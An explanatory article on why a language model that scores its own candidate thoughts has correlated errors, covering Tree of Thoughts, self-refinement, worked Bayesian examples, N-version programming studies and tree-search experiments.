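# Correlated errors when a language model evaluates its own candidate thoughts

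## How one model both proposes and scores its own thoughts

Since 2023, researchers have built reasoning methods that use the same large language model to propose a step towards a solution, or a whole answer, and then to judge that proposal in a separate request. An ordinary computer program uses the judgement to keep the proposal, drop it or send it back for revision. The best-known examples are Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) and Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023).

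These methods depend heavily on the second request, the judgement. The same trained network handles both requests, so gaps in what it learned may make the judgement go wrong where the proposal did. The model has *correlated errors* if, as a judge, it errs more often on the candidates or questions it got wrong as a proposer than it would if the two roles failed independently. If the correlation is strong, the score adds little information, and a search or revision loop can carry a wrong candidate to the end.

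A *candidate thought* is a partial or complete piece of reasoning that a model proposes and a method may then keep, drop or revise. The model is the *generator* when it proposes candidates and the *evaluator* when it judges them. In papers, the evaluator is also called a discriminator, verifier or judge.

### Sampling, and why one attempt may not be enough

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the common rules for picking. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so a second run on the same prompt can produce a different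 line of reasoning and answer.

Ordinary generation has no built-in way to take back a token, and everything after it builds on it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before the answer, has the same weakness, because an early mistake stays in the chain. In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. Yao and colleagues gave 100 of the harder puzzles to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Around 60% of its chain-of-thought attempts could no longer succeed after the first step, such as "4 + 9".

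A single chain of thought solved 4% of these puzzles on average. When the researchers drew 100 chains per puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any chain was right, they solved 49%. *Sampling headroom* is the gap between the accuracy of one sample and the share of problems for which at least one of several samples is correct, here 45 percentage points. If every puzzle had the same 4% chance of being solved on each draw, 100 independent draws would have solved about 98% (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The actual figure is lower because the failures are concentrated on particular puzzles, which the model gets wrong almost every time.

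Having a correct answer among the samples helps only if something can pick it out. One easy way to choose is to take the most frequent answer, which is called self-consistency. It reached only 9% on these puzzles, because a correct answer that appears in only a few of a hundred samples can easily be outvoted. Voting also fails on a *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that a model repeats across most of its samples. An evaluator that could recognise a rare correct candidate would do much better.

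### Tree of Thoughts, step by step

Tree of Thoughts runs the evaluator before the answer is complete. It treats a problem as a tree in which the root is the question and each branch adds one thought. A state is the question plus all the thoughts along one path from the root. A user of the method has to make four decisions.

The size of a thought depends on the task. In the Game of 24, a thought is a line of arithmetic, such as 13 − 9 = 4, with a note of the numbers left over. In a crossword it is a word to fill in, and in a creative writing task it is a short plan for the whole passage. Yao and colleagues wanted thoughts small enough for the model to produce varied, promising candidates and large enough for it to judge their prospects. A whole book is too big to sample well, and a single token is usually too small to judge.

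The model then generates k candidates for the next thought from each state. For long thoughts such as paragraphs, it can answer the same prompt k times independently, because two answers are rarely the same. For short thoughts, independent answers would keep repeating each other, so the model instead lists possible next steps in response to a single prompt. Yao and colleagues chose lists to avoid duplicates, but Sharon warns that models trained to follow human preferences tend to fall back on a few high-probability lines of reasoning, so a list often varies less in meaning than independent samples do.

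The evaluator scores the resulting states in one of two ways. With a *value prompt*, the model rates a single state, giving a number from 1 to 10 or a verdict in words. For the Game of 24 the verdicts are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", according to whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. The prompt contains worked examples in which the model tries a few combinations, or notes that the numbers are all too small or too big, before it gives a verdict. The program runs the prompt three times per thought and combines the answers. With a *vote prompt*, the model compares several states and picks the most promising. Yao and colleagues used votes for creative writing, where a plan is hard to judge in isolation. The model wrote five plans, voted five times, wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted five times again.

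The last component is the search procedure, which uses the scores to select which states to expand. Breadth-first search expands every state it has kept, scores all the new states together, and keeps the b best before moving down a level. The Game of 24 has three levels, and Yao and colleagues kept up to five states at each (b = 5). With this setting, the method solved 74% of the 100 puzzles. Depth-first search follows the most promising state down until it either produces an output or reaches a state whose score is at or below a threshold. In the latter case, it prunes the state, abandoning everything below it, and returns to the parent to try the next candidate.

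Sharon distinguishes judging how promising a partial state is from testing whether a finished state solves the problem. Some earlier descriptions of the method did not separate the two. The distinction matters for self-checking. In the Game of 24, a calculator can do the final test, but if the model does that too, no later check will catch a mistaken verdict.

### One puzzle, with right and wrong scores

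Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The table lists six possible first steps and what follows from each.

| First step | Numbers left | Can they reach 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: 10 − 4 = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 × 6 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: 9 − 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
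| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |

Suppose the program counts a "sure" as 20 points, a "maybe" as 1 and an "impossible" as 0.1, and adds up three verdicts for each state. An evaluator that was always correct would give each of the first four states 60 points and each of the last two 0.3.

Suppose the model misjudges the state 4, 4, 10. It tries 4 + 4 + 10 = 18, then 4 × 4 + 10 = 26, then 4 × 10 − 4 = 36, and concludes "impossible". If it does this three times, the state scores 0.3 and the search drops it, although it was two easy moves from the answer. Breadth-first search never returns to a state it has dropped. This puzzle has other good openings, so the search would probably still succeed, but it would fail on a puzzle with only one.

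The opposite mistake is to keep 4, 9, 23. The state looks close because 23 is one short of 24, but no combination of 4 and 9 gives 1, and no other order of operations works either. One mistaken "sure" and two "maybe" verdicts give it 22 points. If the evaluator answers "maybe" three times for each of the good openings, they score 3 points each and the dead end ranks first. A search that keeps five states then wastes one place on the dead end, and a search that keeps only one state fails.

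The harm each of these mistakes does depends on its depth in the tree. If the search keeps a bad state midway through, it can still reject it at the next level, where only two numbers remain and the arithmetic is simple, but it cannot recover a good state it has pruned. At the last level, false acceptance is the mistake that matters, because the program returns a wrong answer as the solution.

The evaluator can also fail because its prompt leaves out information. In the Game of 24, the value prompt contains only the remaining numbers. Suppose the puzzle is 4, 9, 10 and 13, and the generator writes "13 − 9 = 4" but lists the remaining numbers as 4, 10 and 10 instead of 4, 4 and 10. The evaluator answers "sure" because 4 + 10 + 10 = 24, but it can't tell that the generator copied the numbers incorrectly.

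### Revising one answer, or choosing among several

In the self-refinement loop, which doesn't use a tree, the model first writes a complete draft. The program then prompts it for feedback on the draft, and prompts it again with the draft and the feedback to get a revision. The cycle repeats until the model finds nothing left to fix or the program reaches a limit on rounds. Sharon classes Self-Refine and a related method, Reflexion, as iterative repair because they start with a whole solution and revise it, whereas Tree of Thoughts builds one piece by piece. The same model is the generator when it drafts and revises, and the evaluator when it gives feedback. Its feedback determines both whether to change the draft and what to change.

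Yao and colleagues ran a refinement loop on the Game of 24 for comparison, in which the model received feedback from a program that checked whether its equation was correct. In their creative writing task, the model itself judged whether its passage was already "perfectly coherent". Only the writing loop is self-evaluation, because its feedback comes from the model, although the two loops look similar.

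In *self-selection*, a model chooses one answer from several that it sampled. The generator writes, say, five complete solutions to a problem. The evaluator then either scores each one separately or sees them all together and picks the best, and the program returns the winner. The model doesn't revise the solutions, so self-selection can't return an answer better than the best sample, and sampling headroom limits its possible gain. Self-consistency also chooses among samples, but it does so by counting how often each final answer occurs, without having the model judge them.

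In practice the methods overlap. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes search trees in which each node is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it, so the tree organises many refinement steps. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a variant of the original method, distinguishes models that score partial reasoning (process reward models) from models that score finished answers (outcome reward models). A language model that does either kind of scoring on candidates it proposed is evaluating its own output.

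### The assumption that checking is easier than producing

Tree search, refinement and self-selection all rest on the assumption that a model can judge a candidate better than it can produce one. Otherwise, there would be little reason to trust the model's evaluation over its initial output.

For some tasks the assumption is very plausible. Finding a root of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 takes some ingenuity, but checking whether x = 3 is a root takes one substitution: 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. A finished answer to the Game of 24 is just as easy to check. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics with numeric checkers or programming with unit tests. Those checks happen outside the model, though, so they are little evidence of how well the model would check answers itself.

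Partial states are harder to judge than finished equations, which take one calculation to check. With four numbers there are six pairs to choose from and six results per pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are 36 possible first steps. Each is followed by 18 possible second steps, and each of those by 6 last steps, which makes 3,888 routes in all, many of them duplicates. After the first step 108 routes remain, and after the second only 6. Judging a first step by brute force is therefore 36 times less work than searching the whole puzzle, but it is still the same kind of search. To be certain that 4, 4, 10 can reach 24, the evaluator must find the rest of the solution, and to be certain that 4, 9, 23 cannot, it must rule out every route. It actually tries only a few combinations, so its judgment of an early step is closer to a prediction than to a check.

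Recalling a fact is the clearest case where the assumption fails. A model asked for the birth year of a minor composer can't check its answer by substituting it into an equation. It can only consult the same stored associations that produced the answer, and if those are wrong, a second look tends to confirm the mistake. Knowledge tasks allow only partial checks, and Wei and colleagues describe the scores for these tasks as fragile when noisy in their guidance on choosing search settings for different tasks.

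Even when a solution is easy to check by substitution, the evaluator may skip that step and score the solution on how tidy it looks.

### Terms for the errors, and three ways a self-check fails

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong candidates that the evaluator judges correct. An evaluator that accepts everything has a rate of 100%. The opposite error is rejecting a correct candidate, as the evaluator did when it pruned 4, 4, 10 in the example above.

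Some false acceptances are random sampling errors, and asking the evaluator again helps with those. If an evaluator accepts a given wrong answer one time in five, three independent verdicts will rarely all be wrong. An evaluator's *blind spot* is the set of wrong candidates it accepts every time it is asked. Tree of Thoughts samples three verdicts per thought, which reduces the random errors but does not change the blind spot.

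*Own-error dependence* means that an evaluator accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for its general leniency and for how plausible each model's errors are. These adjustments are needed because strong models tend to make subtler mistakes than weak ones, so raw acceptance rates are weak evidence of an effect of authorship. *Self-preference* means that an evaluator favours its own output over another's by more than the difference in quality justifies. This can happen without any outright error, for instance when a model ranks its own essay above a slightly better one.

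Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, then accepts that answer when it evaluates it. It might do so for three different reasons.

The evaluator may simply be weak and lenient toward every answer. It accepts Sydney, and it would also accept Melbourne or Canberra, regardless of their source. A stricter prompt or a higher acceptance threshold might help, though either may make it reject some correct answers.

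The model may be unable to answer the question in either role, which is a case of shared ignorance. For example, if its training has tied "capital of Australia" to Sydney, it accepts Sydney from any source and rejects Canberra. Making the evaluator stricter does not help, because it already rejects the right answer. Outside information could help, such as a reference work or another model that gets the fact right.

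The evaluator may instead favour its own text. For example, it might accept "Sydney" in its own phrasing but mark down the same claim in another model's phrasing. If the evaluator is responding to familiar wording, hiding the author's name would not remove this bias, but rewording the answer or using a different model as the judge might.

Leniency, shared ignorance and favour look identical in a simple test, because each can lead a model to approve its own wrong answer. Comparing its verdicts on its own wrong answers with those on other models' wrong answers separates out leniency, since a lenient evaluator accepts both at the same rate. Shared ignorance is harder to separate from favour. A model that has stored Sydney as Australia's capital will accept its own "Sydney" and reject another model's "Melbourne", which looks like favour even though the verdicts didn't depend on who wrote the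 answers. The term "own-error dependence" therefore describes a pattern in the verdicts that either shared ignorance or favour can produce.

### Self-scored search in 2026

Letting a model score its own search is still common, but there are now several alternatives. Wei and colleagues report that many systems train separate models to do the scoring, while others reuse the language model itself. RAP, for example, uses the same model to predict both the next state of the problem and the reward for reaching it. Reuse avoids the work of collecting training data and maintaining a second model. Other systems combine sources, for example by adding the model's own evaluation to the results of running its code. The quality of the checks remains a concern. The 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* concludes that Tree of Thoughts makes reasoning richer by branching but leaves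 the validation of steps and the correction of errors "largely uncontrolled".

Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long trace of reasoning before answering, and much of the proposing and evaluating now happens inside that trace. The model can propose a step, test it, find a fault and go back, with no outside program to manage the branches. When it evaluates a step, everything it wrote while generating that step is in its context. The model also gives no separate score that a researcher could compare with the truth, so it is harder to measure how often it misjudges its own steps.

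A model also does not always check its own thoughts. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) contrasts linear traces, which go straight to an answer without verification, with backtracking traces, which revisit earlier decisions. In models trained on a mixture of the two styles, the first few tokens of a trace, such as an opening "Let" or "To", could change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question. In distilled models, which are trained on another model's output, the choice of style depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem, and some traces skipped verification on questions that needed it.

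## Why correlated errors limit self-checking, with worked numbers

The value of a model's approval of its own answer depends on how often the model approves right answers and how often it approves wrong ones. Bayes' rule uses these two rates to update the probability that an answer is right once the model has approved it. The examples below use invented round numbers.

### What one acceptance is worth

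Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. A share pt of all answers is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so

P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and the evaluator accepts every right answer (t = 1). Half of the wrong answers lie in the evaluator's blind spot, and it accepts all of these and 20% of the rest. The share of wrong answers it accepts is then f = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Out of 100 answers, it accepts all 60 right ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so 60/84, or 71%, of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% before the check.

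Acceptance is evidence that an answer is right only if the evaluator's acceptance rate for right answers (t) is higher than its rate for wrong ones (f). An evaluator that accepts 95% of both leaves the probability that an answer is right at 60%. Rejection can be informative even when acceptance is weak evidence. If an evaluator accepts all 60 right answers and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, the 16 answers it rejects are all wrong.

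### Why more votes from the same model add little

An obvious remedy is to have the model check the answer again. The table shows the probability that an answer is right after the same model has accepted it several times in a row. The middle column is calculated as if the checks were independent, each with f = 0.6.

| Acceptances in a row | Assuming independent votes | With the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
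| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 81% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 75% |

If the votes were independent, a wrong answer would pass all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. About 3 of the 40 wrong answers would remain beside the 60 right ones, so about 95% of the remaining answers would be right. In fact, all 20 blind-spot answers pass every vote and almost none of the other 20 do, so only 60 of the remaining 80 answers, or 75%, are right. The first vote removes 16 wrong answers, and later votes remove the 4 remaining ones outside the blind spot. More votes can't remove the blind-spot answers, because the blind spot comes from the trained network and the prompt, which are the same on every vote.

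Requiring unanimous acceptance can even lower the probability that an accepted answer is right. Suppose the evaluator randomly rejects 10% of right answers on each vote. The probability is then 69% after one acceptance, 70% after two, and 64% after five. Requiring another acceptance discards a tenth of the remaining right answers but none of the blind-spot errors. Accepting an answer when at least three of five votes favour it discards far fewer right answers and gives 74%, which is still below the 75% limit.

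*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures how strongly a model's errors correlate across repeated votes. Each model voted several times on which of two responses was better, and the majority decided. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if a model is either always right or always wrong on a given pair. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, it was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because when each vote is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. A formula that assumed independence predicted majority-vote accuracy with a median error of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a formula that allowed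 for the correlation.

On the same measure, the votes on wrong answers in the worked example have a correlation of 0.67, at the low end of what Yang and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because their models judged other models' responses, in pairs, but it suggests that the example is not extreme.

### The ceiling when a search picks one of several candidates

A search or a self-selection method draws several candidates and keeps one that looks good. Suppose each candidate is right with probability p, is an error in the evaluator's blind spot with probability e, and is a visible error with probability v, where p + e + v = 1. The evaluator accepts every right candidate and every blind-spot error, and rejects every visible error. The program draws k candidates, picks one of the accepted ones at random, and fails if the evaluator accepts none. Its chance of success is

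(p / (p + e)) × (1 − vᵏ)

The term 1 − vᵏ is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate. The fraction p/(p + e) is the chance that an accepted candidate is right. It doesn't depend on k, so drawing more candidates makes the program more likely to return something but doesn't make what it returns more likely to be right. With a perfect evaluator, the program would succeed whenever at least one candidate was right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table uses p = 0.2, e = 0.1 and v = 0.7.

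| Candidates (k) | Evaluator with the blind spot | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 55% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 20 | 67% | 99% |

The blind spot lowers the search's success rate by 12 percentage points with five candidates and by 32 with twenty. Beyond twenty, extra computation adds almost nothing, because the success rate can't exceed 0.2/0.3, or 67%.

The ceiling comes from the same posterior formula, with t = 1 and f = e/(1 − p). Here f is 12.5%, so the evaluator catches seven of every eight wrong candidates. The ceiling is still low because eight in ten candidates are wrong, so the evaluator accepts one wrong candidate for every two right ones. On a harder problem with p = 0.05, the same false acceptance rate would give a ceiling of 30%. The evaluator matters most on hard problems, where people also have the most reason to search.

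Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in real programs. They drew many solutions to programming problems from models of different strengths and used the unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the checker. They then ran the accepted programs on larger hidden test suites to see which were correct. The weaker models' accepted programs failed these suites more often. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. People wrote the benchmarks' unit tests, so the result does not depend on a generator and an evaluator sharing a network. Any checker that lets some errors through imposes a ceiling. A model that checks its own work has a further problem, because the errors it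 lets through may be the ones it tends to make.

Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, up to eight times the benefit of a correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. In the formula above, if the penalty for a false acceptance is c times the benefit of a success, the average net benefit is (1 − vᵏ)(p − ce)/(p + e), whose sign doesn't depend on k. It is therefore best to search without limit if c is below p/e, which is 2 in the example, and otherwise not to search at all. The best number in their data can fall between these extremes because problems differ. Those still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

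### Three steps, and what the ceiling assumes

In a tree search, the evaluator chooses at every level. If a solution takes three steps and each step has the 67% ceiling, the chance of getting all three right is at most (2/3)³, or about 30%. With five candidates per step, the chance is 17%. Without an evaluator, a generator that tried each step once would succeed 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Search with a flawed evaluator can therefore do far better than no search but still fall well short of what the generator's candidates make possible.

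The 30% figure assumes that the search keeps one state per level, that a wrong step is fatal and is not detected later, and that errors at different steps are independent. In the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts kept up to five states per level, and dead ends become easier to recognise as fewer numbers remain. If errors at different steps tend to fall on the same problems, the overall success rate is higher than 30%, and it reaches 67% if they coincide completely.

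The calculation of the single-step ceiling also treats every problem as having the same p and e. With the averages still at p = 0.2 and e = 0.1, half of the problems could have p = 0.4 and e = 0, and the other half p = 0 and e = 0.2. An unlimited search would then solve 50% of them. If instead half had p = 0.02 and e = 0, and the rest had p = 0.38 and e = 0.2, it would solve 83%. Average rates alone don't determine the limit, so a researcher who wants to predict it has to measure p and e for each problem.

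The random choice among accepted candidates matters even more. Suppose the evaluator gives graded scores and always ranks blind-spot errors above right answers, perhaps because they are tidier. Success then peaks at about 42% with five candidates and falls to 12% with twenty, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a blind-spot error. If the evaluator always ranks right answers above blind-spot errors, it does as well as a perfect evaluator.

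The program could also return the most frequent accepted answer. In the example, right answers outnumber blind-spot errors two to one, so with enough candidates this rule would succeed almost every time, removing the 67% ceiling. The rule requires answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers, and it fails on a self-consistent error that the evaluator accepts.

The formula assumes that the evaluator accepts every right candidate and catches every visible error. If it accepted only half of the right candidates, the ceiling would fall from 67% to 50%. If it instead accepted 5% of the visible errors at random, the ceiling would fall to 60%, but repeated votes would remove these random mistakes and bring it back towards 67%.

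### A bound on what repeated self-critique can reveal

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, gives a general version of the repeated-vote argument. The work is a preprint without peer review, and it contains no experiments. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let G be the candidate, T whether it is correct, and A₁ to Aₖ the accept-or-reject verdicts from k rounds of self-critique. Z is a hidden variable that marks the kinds of question on which the model struggles in both roles. The bound is

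I(T; A₁…Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

Given the candidate, the verdicts together provide at most as much information about correctness as Z would, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

The verdicts and Z together carry the information Z has about whether the candidate is correct, plus whatever the verdicts add once Z is known. Brilliant assumes that once the candidate and Z are fixed, the verdicts are independent of whether the candidate is correct, so they add nothing. The verdicts alone can't carry more information than the verdicts and Z together, so they carry at most as much as Z, which proves the bound.

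The five-vote example satisfies this assumption if Z marks whether an answer is an ordinary error or one that always looks right to the evaluator. Before any check, the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct is 0.97 bits. One vote removes 0.25 bits on average, and no number of votes can remove more than 0.32. Five independent votes with the same false acceptance rate would remove 0.79. According to Brilliant, someone who counts each acceptance as fresh evidence will grow increasingly confident in a wrong answer. The middle column of the table of votes shows this effect.

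The result follows from the modelling assumption, so it can't show that real self-checks fail in this way. An evaluator usually sees the question as well as the answer, and it might learn about correctness directly from the question. For example, an evaluator that actually substituted x = 3 into an equation would break the assumption. Brilliant says that the bound covers only the case where the shared blind spot has already corrupted what the evaluator learns from the question.

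Another difficulty is that anyone can define Z after seeing the errors so that the assumption holds, and such a Z may contain so much information that the bound rules out nothing. Brilliant therefore proposes fixing Z in advance and suggests using an existing list of 17 error categories, drawn from the mistakes of 83 models. The preprint leaves testing this proposal to future work. Until someone tests it, the measured accuracy of repeated votes is better evidence about actual models than the theorem is.

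### The older question of whether separate programs fail separately

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program without consulting each other, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority output. Redundant hardware had succeeded because spare parts usually wear out independently, and designers hoped that separately written programs would also fail independently.

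Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independently written programs need not fail independently. They considered all the programs that a population of programmers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. If two programs are drawn at random from that population, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. The failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input, meaning that no input is harder than another.

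Their illustration uses two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The results are correlated because the coins share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

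The same formula gives the second row of the table of votes. In that example, each vote accepts half of the wrong answers with probability 1 and the rest with probability 0.2, so the acceptance probability has mean 0.6 and variance 0.16. The probability that two votes both accept a wrong answer is 0.6² + 0.16 = 0.52, compared with 0.36 if their errors were independent. Repeated votes fit the theory better than programmers do, because separate samples from one model on one prompt are independent draws.

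For a generator and an evaluator, the variance becomes a covariance between how hard a question is to answer and how hard the answer is to judge. Suppose easy and hard questions are equally common, the generator fails on 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones, and the evaluator fails on 10% and 50%. Both fail on the same question 18% of the time, compared with 12% if their errors were independent. Errors can be correlated in this way even if the model doesn't favour or recognise its own work. If the evaluator's error rates were swapped, to 50% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, both would fail on only 6% of questions, which is why an evaluator with different weaknesses is attractive.

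Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs, so they worked through hypothetical distributions. In one, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with shared difficulty, reaching that rate took 17 versions. If more than half of the population of programs fails on certain inputs, adding versions doesn't help on those inputs and usually makes a wrong majority more likely. These inputs are the counterpart of an evaluator's blind spot. As the number of versions grows, the overall failure rate approaches the frequency of those inputs. In one of the distributions, the rate was lowest with 7 versions and rose with more.

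*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported measurements on 27 real programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

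Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed on the same input. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such inputs, given the individual failure rates. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults involved more than one program.

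Advocates of N-version programming, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had followed no strict development method and had tested too little. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any their critics had published, and that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had also rejected independence. They stressed that they had rejected independence only for this one problem and had never concluded that N-version programming doesn't work. In their experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, so voting cut failures about seventeenfold. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been near one in a million, about forty times lower than the observed rate.

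The reply also reports that programs often failed on the same input because of quite different faults in unrelated parts of the code. This applies to language models too, since an evaluator can miss the generator's mistake without repeating it. It may only need to make a mistake of its own on the same hard question.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment on the same missile problem, using programs from 23 language models instead of students. Groups of versions were again more reliable on average than single programs. But using several different models doesn't guarantee independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten different judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

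## Tree search experiments that vary the quality of the evaluator

If the evaluator limits a search, changing only the evaluator should change how many problems the search solves. Researchers have tested this by switching the evaluator off, swapping in another model, or simulating an evaluator with a chosen error rate. The results mostly indicate that search needs good scores. They are much weaker evidence about correlated errors, because most of the experiments either left these out or couldn't separate their effect from that of an evaluator that is simply weak.

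### The original Tree of Thoughts results

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 in May 2023, so its absolute figures are out of date. On the Game of 24, a single chain of thought solved 4% of the puzzles, tree search that kept one state per level solved 45%, and tree search that kept five solved 74%. A search that keeps five states can still succeed when GPT-4 doesn't rank the best one first, so much of the 29-point difference between the two searches probably comes from puzzles where GPT-4's scores were roughly right but not exact.

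They also paired GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 on the same game.

| Generator | GPT-3.5 as evaluator | GPT-4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 74% |

A better generator added 43 to 45 points, and a better evaluator added 10 to 12. Yao and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in this game is proposing good steps.

Search improved GPT-4's accuracy only slightly on tasks where the model was already strong. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and from 82% to 83% on 100 questions from StrategyQA, which mixes reasoning with general knowledge. Differences that small could be chance. Yao and colleagues attributed the StrategyQA result to missing knowledge, not weak reasoning. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites later experiments in which Tree of Thoughts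 did worse than a plain chain of thought or a majority vote.

In the creative writing task, GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. It wrote the passages, chose among them by vote, and graded the results from 1 to 10. Tree search averaged 7.56, against 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for writing the passage directly. Because GPT-4 both chose and graded the passages, tree search could have scored highest by selecting for preferences peculiar to GPT-4, even if its passages were no better.

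Some of the researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each passage. They preferred the tree-search passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similar. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The advantage is therefore probably real, though the readers were the method's inventors. The self-refinement loop raised GPT-4's own grade for directly written passages from 6.19 to 7.67, but nobody checked that improvement with a blind human comparison.

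### The crossword that the evaluator would not allow

In the crossword experiment, the evaluator's mistakes are easy to trace. The 20 test puzzles were 5 × 5 grids with five clues across and five down. The program searched depth-first, adding one word at a time without changing letters already in place. After each word, GPT-4 judged whether each open clue could still have an answer that fit the letters fixed by crossing words. If it judged any clue impossible, the program pruned the board. This works well for the clue "To heap" with the letters T, M, blank, S, blank, because no word fits and the board must contain a mistake.

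| Version | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 15.6% | 1% (average of 10 attempts) |
| Tree search with pruning | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| The same search, with the best board it reached | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Tree search without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| One path, without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

Without pruning, the search found the correct solution for 4 of the 20 puzzles, including 3 that the pruning search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. It returned only one of the four solutions because the program always output the deepest board it had explored, which was often not the correct one.

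Yao and colleagues noticed that the evaluator sometimes labelled words impossible on boards that were solved. They suggest this happened because small crosswords use rare or obsolete words that GPT-4 didn't recognise. One was "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which GPT-4 treated as a misspelling of "agenda".

A generator that hasn't learned the word "agend" is unlikely to propose it. The word can still appear on the crossword board, because five correct answers in one direction fill in all the answers in the other. When GPT-4 then evaluates the board, the same gap in its vocabulary makes it reject a correct solution. Repeating the evaluation would rarely help, but a dictionary would, and Yao and colleagues propose looking words up in outside sources.

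This error is the reverse of a blind spot, since the evaluator rejects something right, but the cause is the same. It is also an example of shared ignorance, with no sign that GPT-4 treated its own boards differently from anyone else's. The evidence is thin, with 20 puzzles and one named word. Pruning still helped overall. Without it, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5% because the search spent its 100 steps on hopeless boards.

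### How accurate an evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Ziru Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how search performance depends on the evaluator's accuracy. CodeLlama-13B wrote all the programs, which were SQL database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and Python solutions to GSM8K problems. The paper compared three ways of using an evaluator. Re-ranking draws several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction rewrites a program for up to ten rounds. The tree search builds a program one clause or line at a time.

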